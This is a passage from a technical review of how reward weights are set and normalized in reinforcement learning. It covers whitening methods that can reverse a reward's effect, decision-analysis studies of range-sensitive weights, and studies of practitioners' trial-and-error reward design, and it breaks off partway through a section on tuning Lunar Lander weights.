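If a is larger than b, this quantity is negative whenever ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), and training then pushes the second reward down. The threshold is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3, while equal weights never cause a reversal. The table shows results for weights of 1 and 0.3 as the correlation rises. Its middle column gives the weights that an ordinary sum applies to the uncorrelated components.

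| Correlation | Ordinary sum, weights on the components | WAS-PO, weights on the normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.00 and 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 and 0.55 | 1.03 and 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.03 and 0.72 | 1.27 and −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.87 | 2.94 and −2.01 |

Olaleye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics and found that WAS-PO lowered the format reward despite its positive weight. Accuracy had a weight of 1. Format had a weight of 0.3 and counted only for correct answers, so the two rewards were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.98 at step 10). WAS-PO gave the largest advantages to correct answers that ignored the required format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards reached 0.86.

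As the model dropped the format, the true correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO uses a slowly updated average of past correlations, which probably stayed above the threshold until at least step 58. The condition on the format reward had created the high correlation. The same kind of condition made length weights more responsive in the *GDPO* experiments. A developer who combines such a condition with whitening and unequal weights risks reversing the effect of the reward with the smaller weight.

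Reversals do not always harm training. When the same model learned to call tools with three or four rewards, WAS-PO's average correlations implied negative weights on length and, with four rewards, on structure as well, but training did not collapse. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that the length reward varied too little for a reversal to matter much, whereas the mathematics model could drop the format without losing accuracy.

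The table below gives their tool-calling results. Training reward is the weighted total averaged over 500 steps and can be compared only within a row. Accuracy is measured on prompts not used in training.

| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
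| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned nearly 4 per cent more training reward than GDPO and was ahead in all ten pairs of runs. This gain did not carry over to accuracy on new prompts. With three rewards, the difference in accuracy was within the noise. With four, WAS-PO was 0.03 lower, but accuracy scores exist for only two runs per method. Olaleye and colleagues advise against using WAS-PO to improve accuracy on new prompts.

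The gain in training reward may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also normalizes over the whole batch, while GDPO normalizes within each prompt's group. Olaleye and colleagues tested a version without whitening only with two rewards. It did about as badly as WAS-PO there, so batch normalization probably caused most of that shortfall. Neither method maximizes the training score, which counts raw rewards at their stated weights, so a higher score is not evidence that WAS-PO applied the intended weights.

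*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a correction for correlation that, when combined with GDPO, multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so the ratios between the weights don't change. The paper presents this as proof that the methods are compatible and does not claim that the combination always improves on GDPO.

### Independent comparisons

The tests by Olaleye and colleagues are also an independent check on GDPO. Training with GDPO gave clearly higher training reward than GRPO with three and four rewards, but higher accuracy on new prompts only with three. With three rewards, GRPO's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.076. These results are less favourable to GDPO than the tool-calling results of Liu and colleagues, who used a model of the same size but a different evaluation.

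Results on other tasks are mixed. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to caption images, with equally weighted rewards for precision, coverage and language. Normalizing each reward separately raised a score for correctness and completeness from 43.3 before training to 52.0, while summing the rewards before normalizing lowered it to 38.0. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) likewise found GDPO more effective for an image generator trained with a learned preference score and a pass-or-fail checklist.

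In *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a language model modified drug molecules to improve some properties while preserving others. The starting model succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time. Training on a plain average across properties lowered this to 24.2 per cent with GRPO and 9.5 per cent with GDPO. Rules that put more emphasis on the worst property raised the rates to 39.7 per cent with GRPO and 37.3 per cent with GDPO. Gao and colleagues then converted each property to a score between 0 and 1, with a slope that depends on how large a change counts as meaningful for that property. The success rate rose to 48.9 per cent with GRPO and 47.0 per cent with GDPO.

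That last step fixes the scales in advance, based on what the numbers mean in chemistry. It improved both algorithms by about ten points, far more than the gap between them. Together with *MO-GRPO*'s test of fixed statistics, this suggests that some of the reported advantage of separate normalization comes from comparing it with badly scaled sums.

### What a weight of 0.3 means

Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the correctness reward and 0.05 for the length reward, both within each group and across the batch. The table gives the value of one raw unit of length reward in units of correctness.

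| Method | What the 0.3 multiplies | Value at a correlation of 0.5 | Value at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed GRPO | The raw reward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GDPO | The reward in group standard deviations | 3 | 3 |
| WAS-PO | The uncorrelated component tied to length | 0.35 | −2.4 |

The GRPO row holds within a prompt but not across prompts, because GRPO gives more influence to prompts whose total rewards vary little. Olaleye and colleagues treat GRPO as following the raw weighted sum. This is exact only without the division by the standard deviation. A weighted version of MO-GRPO would give the same values as GDPO.

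Published weights are hard to interpret without the standard deviation of each reward. The *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026), on a document-reading system, normalizes each reward separately and then applies weights of 1.0 for text, 0.8 for formulas, 0.8 for tables and 0.5 for structure. If the structure reward had half the standard deviation of the text reward, a one-unit change in either raw reward would count equally, even though the report describes the weights as putting accurate reading ahead of structure.

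A developer may have chosen the raw scale of each reward on purpose. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point and a dangerous one loses 100. Normalizing each reward separately discards the factor of 100, and the developer would have to restore it through the weights without knowing the standard deviations in advance. Similarly, a length bonus may have a narrow range because the developer wanted it to matter only slightly. In these cases, GDPO and MO-GRPO replace the scale the developer chose with one that depends on the model's current behaviour. *MO-GRPO* acknowledges that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

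The objection is weaker for learned reward models, because often nobody chose their scales. Whitening is harder to defend for a safety reward. If that reward is highly correlated with a more heavily weighted one, whitening could make the effective weight on safety negative, which would train the model to be less safe. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer prevents its effective weight from becoming negative.

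## Experiments on whether people adjust weights to ranges

Under min-max normalization, someone has to restate the weights whenever a range changes. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have tested whether people do this, mostly by asking students to choose cars or apartments on paper. Most participants adjusted their weights too little, and the shortfall depended heavily on the question they were asked.

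### The requirement and how to measure departures from it

Swing weights come from multi-attribute value theory, a part of decision analysis. In this theory, each option gets a score on every attribute (the field's word for an objective), from 0 at the worst level in the range to 1 at the best, and its total is a weighted sum of those scores. Each weight must therefore be proportional to the value of going from the worst level to the best. If every unit is worth the same, that value is the value of one unit multiplied by the range, so when the range doubles and the person's tastes stay the same, the weight must double relative to the others.

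Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, turned this requirement into a measure, the range sensitivity index. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives a version that uses the odds of a weight, w/(1 − w):

index = (new stated odds − old odds)/(new required odds − old odds)

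The index is 1 for full adjustment, 0 for no adjustment, and negative for a change in the wrong direction. Suppose the delivery robot's designer gives deliveries and safety equal swing weights, and the safety range then shrinks from 8 points to 4. The odds on safety should fall from 1 to 0.5, so the safety weight should fall from 0.5 to 0.33. If the designer lowers it only to 0.45, the index is 0.36.

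### What participants did when ranges changed

In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) had 24 psychology students evaluate apartments and sites for a liquefied gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students gave the least important attribute 10 points and scored the others as multiples of it, with instructions to take the ranges into account. They repeated the exercise with a different range on one attribute. For example, the number of break-ins a year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other.

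Four students could not follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 stayed the same. Only one of the 40 weights was correct, but the errors changed the best option in only 3 cases. The required changes were fairly small, so random variation in the students' answers may have hidden some real sensitivity to the ranges.

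A second experiment, with 69 students, used a much larger change and a much simpler task. Three cars differed only in weight and fuel economy, which ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The experimenter counted fuel economy as twice as important as weight, then doubled every car's miles per gallon and asked what the importance weights should now be. The correct answer is a ratio of 4 to 1, or weights of 0.8 for fuel economy and 0.2 for car weight. In a group of 34 students, 24 said the importance weights should not change and 5 gave the right answer.

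The remaining students were told that the weights should change. Twice as many of them lowered the weight on fuel economy as raised it, and 13 gave weights that did not sum to one. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the wording of the instructions confused them. The choice of attribute may also have contributed. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so a student thinking about fuel bills had a reason to lower the weight. The experimenter's scores rose evenly with miles per gallon, which rules out this reasoning, but students could easily have missed that.

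Later experimenters compared methods of obtaining weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted too little both when they stated ratios of importance directly and when their weights were inferred by regression, though the shortfall was smaller with regression. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested direct importance ratings, swing weights and trade-off judgments in two experiments. The table gives the index values from Monat's review.

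| Study | Method | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Von Nitzsch and Weber | Direct ratios and regression | 0.17 to 0.75, mean 0.34 |
| Fischer | Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Fischer | Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Fischer | Trade-off judgments | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The ordering of the methods seems fairly robust. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) also found that swing and trade-off weights were significantly more sensitive to ranges than direct ratios. Weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives them from pairwise comparisons of importance, were no more sensitive to ranges than direct ratios.

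Direct ratings do sometimes change with the range, however. Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink found in *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* that changing the range affected all five of their measures, including people's own ratings of importance. In Monat's account of a 1991 study by Beattie and Baron, weights did not change with the range in five experiments out of six. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they relied on the range.

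### Eliciting swing and trade-off weights

To elicit swing weights, an analyst starts from an imaginary option with the worst available level of every attribute. In one of Monat's experiments, this was a car that cost $23,100, did 22 miles per gallon, and scored 5 out of 10 for performance and 4 out of 10 for style. The best available levels were $22,900, 26 miles per gallon, 8 for performance and 7 for style. The buyer chooses which one attribute they would most want to raise from its worst level to its best, and that improvement gets 100 points. The buyer then rates the other improvements relative to it. For example, if raising performance from 5 to 8 gets 100 points, the analyst asks how many points raising style from 4 to 7 should get. If the buyer gives 100 points to performance, 60 to style, 30 to fuel economy and 10 to price, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3,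 0.15 and 0.05.

The trade-off procedure replaces ratings with a search for two options that the person likes equally. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out the steps, which for the delivery robot would be:

1. Find the most important objective. The designer compares a robot with 10 deliveries and a safety score of 0 with one that has no deliveries and a safety score of 8. Suppose the designer prefers the first, so deliveries matter most over these ranges.
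2. Find a point of indifference. The designer compares the robot with no deliveries and a safety score of 8 with one that makes x deliveries at a safety score of 0, and raises x until the two are equally good. Suppose this happens at 8 deliveries.
3. Solve for the weights. Eight deliveries score 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the weight on safety is 0.8 times the weight on deliveries. Since the weights sum to one, they are 0.44 and 0.56.

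If better brakes narrow the safety range to half a point, a designer who values a safety point at one delivery will answer 0.5 deliveries in the second step. The weight on safety then falls to 0.05 without the designer having to think about weights.

Fischer explains the ordering of the methods by proposing that weights become more sensitive to ranges the more a task makes people compare values across attributes. For example, a person can rate the importance of safety without looking at the safety scores, but has to look at them to answer a trade-off question.

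Both methods have other biases. Fischer's trade-off judgments gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. Sun and colleagues describe a mechanism that may partly explain this. People adjust an attribute upwards from its worst value and tend to stop too soon, so a small amount of it appears to match a full swing on another attribute. They had 336 people weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops, adjusting either the most important attribute to match the others or the others to match the least important one. The average weight on the middle attribute was 0.27 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, and for one participant it differed by 0.66. According to earlier work that Sun and colleagues describe, swing weights are too even, with too little weight on the most important attributes.

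### How the worst car wins

In an example from Monat, a buyer choosing among three cars gives price a weight of 0.7 and three other attributes 0.1 each, but the cars' prices barely differ.

| Attribute | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

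The Accord is clearly better on everything except price, where it costs $200 more than the Cavalier. Rescaling each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10 turns that $200 into the full width of the scale. On price, the Accord scores 0, the Saturn 5 and the Cavalier 10. The totals are:

- Accord: 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.0
- Saturn: 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 3.33 = 4.08
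- Cavalier: 0.7 × 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 7.0

(Monat's paper prints the Accord's total as 0.3, an error that doesn't change the ranking.) With these weights, a $200 saving is worth 0.7, and the Accord's advantages in fuel economy, performance and style are together worth 0.3, or about $86.

To correct the weights, Monat assumes that the buyer had an $8,000 range of prices in mind when choosing 0.7. The actual range is one fortieth of that. The ranges of the other attributes are also narrower than the buyer imagined, but only by factors of three to five. Full adjustment lowers the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord wins with a score of 8.2, against 2.4 for the Saturn and 1.8 for the Cavalier.

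Monat then tries an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weights. The weight on price falls only to 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat concludes that even fairly good adjustment can be too little. But the margin is thin, and the two cars tie when the weight on price is 0.5, which corresponds to an index of about 0.63. Nearly every value in Fischer's range for trade-off judgments would therefore put the Accord ahead. An index measured with moderate changes of range also may not hold for a fortyfold change.

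### Global scales or local ranges

Monat keeps the weights and instead sets scales that don't depend on which cars are on offer. The analyst asks the buyer which price would deserve a 10 and which a 0. If the answers are $12,000 and $20,000, the three cars score 4.875, 5 and 5.125 on price. With a fuel-economy scale from 12 to 35 miles per gallon and the original 0–10 ratings for performance and style, the original weights give totals of 5.52 for the Accord, 4.98 for the Saturn and 4.92 for the Cavalier. The Accord's three advantages are now worth about $885. Monat's own table shows a wider lead for the Accord because it uses different weights and leaves performance and style on local scales.

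Monat argues that people think of importance as a lasting value and resist changing it because the options have changed. Safety remains vital to someone comparing several very safe bridges, even if the small differences in safety between them do not matter. A method that requires a tiny weight on safety therefore feels wrong. People also seem to judge things against everything they have come across. When Monat asked 42 people to rate two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88 per cent said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew.

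Monat tested the two approaches on 42 students and staff, using similar cars priced at about $23,000. With global scales and plain importance weights, the Accord scored highest for everyone, and the Saturn scored above the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, the Accord did not score highest for one person, and the Cavalier scored above the Saturn for six. A test with televisions gave a similar result, and one with guitars showed almost no difference between the approaches. In the car test, the median swing weight on price was 0.11 among people for whom the two approaches gave the same result and 0.33 among those for whom the results differed, although the price range was only $200.

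These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Monat chose cases where local scaling was likely to fail and decided in advance which ranking was right. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier for one extra mile per gallon and one extra point of style, and a buyer could reasonably prefer the cheaper Cavalier.

Global scales also do not remove the need to match weights to ranges. The highest price that participants considered terrible varied from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose two buyers both call $18,000 an excellent price and give price the same weight, but one names $31,000 as terrible and the other $60,000. A dollar counts less than a third as much for the second buyer. Unless the second buyer cares that much less about money, that buyer's weight on price should have been higher. Monat believes that people have such ranges in mind when they talk about importance, but acknowledges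 that nobody has confirmed this. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of that range.

Decision analysts who prefer local ranges base their argument on the weighted-sum formula. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* notes that a weighted sum represents preferences accurately only if the weights are proportional to the value of unit changes in the scores. Swing questions elicit that value, while questions about importance do not. Fischer adds that the available options may be so close together on a global scale that they look the same. People adjust swing weights too little when the range changes, but they adjust direct ratings far less.

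Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt proposed both remedies in 1978. One is to stop using the word "importance" and ask people to compare steps between levels. The other is to define ranges that cover a plausible set of options and keep them fixed. An analyst can combine them by fixing a wide range and then asking what a swing across the whole of it is worth. If the swing question and the scores use the same range, the result is a correct exchange rate, and it stays correct when a new option arrives. Monat objects that this accounts for the range twice, but that happens only if the question and the scores use different ranges.

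### When the range changes the preference

All these experiments assume that people have a stable exchange rate, which their weights fail to express. Some evidence from economics suggests that the rate itself can change. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases. Somerville estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 per cent more. These results fit the theory of relative thinking, in which a fixed price difference seems smaller when the range of prices is wider.

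If so, errors in stating weights do not fully explain a low index. When a wider price range makes each dollar matter less, the value of the full swing grows proportionally less than the range, so the correct weight does too.

The effect can also go in the opposite direction. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same, one offering £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two widened the range of either the pay or the number of tasks. With only these two attributes, the range made almost no difference, as 48.1 per cent preferred the 9-task contract when the range of tasks was wide and 47.3 per cent when the range of pay was wide. When the contracts also included two other kinds of work, the figures were 43.4 and 30.5 per cent, so a wide range of pay drew people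 towards the better-paid contract. Offering a bonus for deciding within 30 seconds produced a similar shift even with two attributes.

Range is probably not the whole explanation either. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added an option inside the existing ranges, and it still changed how people chose among the others.

### From car buyers to reward designers

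The delivery robot example shows what the measured indices would mean for a designer who normalizes rewards. When an engineer added the reckless policy D, the safety range grew from 8 points to 40, and the designer had to raise the normalized weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.82 to keep the old exchange rate. With an index of 0.34, von Nitzsch and Weber's average, the designer would raise the weight only to 0.69, and the robot would hurry. With Fischer's 0.62 for swing weights, the designer would raise it to 0.76, and the robot would take care at crossings. The robot takes care if the index is above about 0.54, so the question used to elicit the weights could decide its behaviour.

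The participants in these experiments were not setting rewards, so the figures may not carry over to engineers. An engineer who knows the formula may simply calculate the new weight. Reward scales are often as unfamiliar as Beattie and Baron's invented ones, which could make engineers pay more attention to ranges than car buyers do. Engineers can also change the weights after seeing how the trained agent behaves, whereas the participants had no such feedback. But engineers often learn the ranges only after training, while a car buyer can see every option before stating a weight.

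When designers apply weights to raw rewards and those weights are exchange rates, the weights should not change with the range, so insensitivity to it does no harm. But the experiments give reason to doubt that a rating of importance is an exchange rate. A designer who says "safety 0.7" without looking at any safety scores has given the kind of answer that scored 0.12 in Fischer's experiments, and the training code will still convert it into a precise number of deliveries per safety point.

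## Surveys and studies of practitioners who set reward weights

Most designers of reinforcement learning systems seem to set their weights by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely, often by writing to their authors. The eight teams that described how they designed their reward had all started with a linear reward function, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

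Practitioners also design rewards by trial and error outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error, as when a designer watches a trained agent, realizes that the reward leaves out something important, and corrects it. They object to changing the weights merely because a particular algorithm then learns better. Weights changed this way reflect both what the designer wants and what helped one algorithm within one training budget, and a reader can't separate the two. Readers often lack context as well, since only one of the ten papers fully reported the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode.

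### What published driving rewards charge for a crash

The paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator, used a reward with five weighted terms:

reward = 1 × progress in metres + 0.05 × gain in speed in km/h − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × overlap with the pavement − 2 × overlap with the other lane

Knox and colleagues describe damage as running from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points from the reward. The car regains those points by moving forward 0.02 millimetres. Leaving the lane completely subtracts 2 points, as much as 100,000 wrecks.

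They then estimated the total reward for three versions of a one-kilometre trip.

| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trip that is certain to end in a crash therefore scores 501 points more than staying parked. To make staying parked score higher, the designer would have to raise the damage weight above 501, which is 25 million times its current value. For the car to drive only if it crashed on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the weight would have to be about one million.

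An agent trained on this reward still has an incentive to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the remaining progress. But that incentive gets weaker as the car nears its destination. Ten metres from the end, a crash loses the agent 10 points of progress and 2 points for leaving the lane.

The absurd rate depends on the unit in which the simulator reports damage. If a wreck counted as 50 million units, the same weight of 0.00002 would subtract 1,000 points, about as many as the agent earns on the whole trip. Nobody can tell from the weight alone whether the designer was careless about crashes.

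In other papers, the crash penalty is small relative to the rewards a car can accumulate in a fraction of a second. In a roundabout task, a crash subtracted 10 points, but the car could gain 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it could offset the penalty in about 0.2 seconds of driving. Another system subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle and awarded up to 60 points every tenth of a second for speed.

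Knox and colleagues could make these estimates for nine of the ten papers. In seven, the trip that ended in a crash earned more reward than staying parked, though one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. In the other two, the crash earned less than staying parked, but driving still earned more on average as long as fewer than about one trip in six ended in a crash in one paper, and fewer than about one in 26 in the other. By their estimate, even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would earn more than staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

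These calculations use assumed speeds and distances and leave out discounting. Leaving out discounting matters little in the CARLA case, since the progress comes before the crash and discounting would shrink the penalties more than the reward for progress.

The designers probably didn't think crashes mattered this little. A severe penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly to stay parked, just as simulated arms with high effort weights learned to stay still, so the designers may have chosen a low penalty to get learning started. Knox and colleagues accept that this problem is real but suggest not addressing it in the definition of the task. The designer would first set the true crash weight, then train with a lower one and raise it to the true value as the car improved.

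They also suggest expressing every term in money, which would make weights unnecessary. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, or $11.60 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. Other terms, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, would need new estimates of what people would pay to avoid them.

### Four numbers in a small grid world

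Nobody knows what the right weights were in the driving papers, so Booth and colleagues gave 30 people a task with a known answer. In Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks.

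Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train as many agents as they liked within the hour. They could have chosen a correct reward from the start by giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

Because every episode has the same length, shifting or rescaling all four values together doesn't change the best policy, so choosing the four values amounts to choosing only two numbers.

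Even so, 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. Most of these failures appeared only when food and water were far apart. When the two were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked.

One participant's reward was −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These values are a sensible rating of the four situations, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry and seldom thirsty, so it collects about 0.45 points a step. It could instead walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and walk back. A rough calculation gives the average reward per step on the smaller of the study's two grids.

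| Behaviour | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Travel between water and food | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Travelling to the food earns more reward when the food is near. When it is far, thirst often returns before the agent arrives, and the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. The correct reward gives nothing there, so it can't produce this result.

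Booth and colleagues attribute most of the invalid rewards to participants judging how good each situation was in itself, although the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode. In their transcripts, 83 per cent of participants set values this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned accumulation. The participant who wrote the reward above did mention it, warning that an agent might prefer to "accumulate positive rewards at the water", but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for being there.

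Just as ratings of importance don't account for the range of each objective, these ratings of situations don't account for how long the agent spends in each one. A person may write 0.5 to mean "half as good as the best situation", but the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so two steps in that situation count as much as one step in the best.

The participants were experts in a loose sense, since a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, and they had only an hour. On the other hand, real tasks have more reward terms and no known answer. Someone who tests a reward in one layout, as these participants did each time they trained an agent, may also never see it fail in another.

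### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97 per cent added rewards beyond the goal. Booth and colleagues then used three standard algorithms to test every reward the participants had tried. They called a participant's final reward overfitted if one of that participant's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) submitted an overfitted reward.

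The criterion for "clearly better" is easy to meet, since it required only 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or four more steps per 200-step episode. With several rewards and three algorithms, an earlier reward could sometimes meet it by chance. The figure also excludes the algorithm the participant had chosen, so it shows that the final rewards often transferred badly but is weaker evidence that participants had tuned them to one algorithm.

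Some differences were far too large to be due to chance. One participant tried the values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the same order as before, then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. With one standard algorithm, agents trained on the first set averaged 28 steps per episode without hunger, and those trained on the second averaged 0.2. The second set is roughly the first multiplied by 100. Multiplying every value by exactly 100 would not change the best policy, but a learning algorithm may learn poorly from rewards that large. The values also changed relative to each other, so their size may not fully explain the difference.

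In a larger computational experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then repeated the ranking with a different discount factor or learning rate. The rank correlations between the lists ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward's success under one setting barely predicted its success under another. However, many of the rewards did not encode the task properly, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best as well as how easily an agent learns it.

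They advise writing the reward down twice, once as the definition of the task and once as a setting of the algorithm that the designer may tune freely. For weights, this would mean keeping the agreed exchange rates separate from any adjustments that help training.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Trial and error is slow partly because a designer has to train an agent to learn anything about a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person who knows the task compares recorded runs, or trajectories, and says which are better. The designer computes the return of each run under a proposed reward and counts how often the two rankings agree. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

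(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only in the person's judgement. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

In their example, a car can complete a trip, stay parked or crash. A fourth option is a gamble that completes the trip nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. The first column of returns below is theirs, and the other two are modified versions of it.

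| Option | Person's rank | Original returns | All returns doubled | Only the crash doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the trip | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 3 | 4 | 8 | −1 |
| Crash | 4 | −50 | −100 | −100 |
| Alignment score | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The four options form six pairs. Under the original returns, five pairs are in the same order as in the person's ranking and one is reversed, because the gamble scores above staying parked. The result is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

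Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number multiplies every difference between two returns by that number without changing its sign, so every pair keeps its order and the score stays the same. Changing a single weight can change the order. Once the penalty for a crash exceeds 90 points, the gamble ranks below staying parked and the score rises to 1.

The score therefore depends on exchange rates, not on the overall size of the reward. This suits a designer who wants to know whether the weights express the right preferences, but the score can't detect problems caused by size alone, such as a reward too large for the algorithm or for the strength of its entropy bonus.

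The score's value also depends on which runs are compared. If no pair of runs puts two objectives in conflict, the score can't detect a wrong exchange rate between those objectives. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 runs. With 100 runs the correlation was 0.98, but few people would want to rank that many.

### Choosing between two rewards

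Muslimani and colleagues tested the alignment score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Each practitioner made four choices seeing only the rewards and a ranking of 12 runs, four with the alignment scores added, and four with the scores and a plot of the rankings. Without the score, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time with the score and 95 per cent with both the score and the plot. They also reported less mental effort.

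The test conditions favoured the score. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, whereas a real expert would have made some mistakes, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The two rewards in a pair also usually differed widely in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended with fewer than two hunger-free steps per episode, compared with 30 to 52 for those trained on the better one.

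In all 11 of those pairs, the worse reward function gave the agent a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one did not. In one pair, this was the only difference. With values of −5, 0, 3.25 and 5, agents averaged 32 steps without hunger, but raising the second value, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, from 0 to 1.5 cut this to 1.2. A participant who had noticed the problem of waiting at the water could have answered nearly every question without a score, and three participants did get all their unaided choices right. The other eight had the same information but made at least one mistake, which again suggests that it is hard to see how reward accumulates from a list of values.

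### Tuning eight weights

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners had to set the weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The reward has eight terms. Four measure changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs on the ground, and the other four cover the use of each of two engines, crashing and landing safely.

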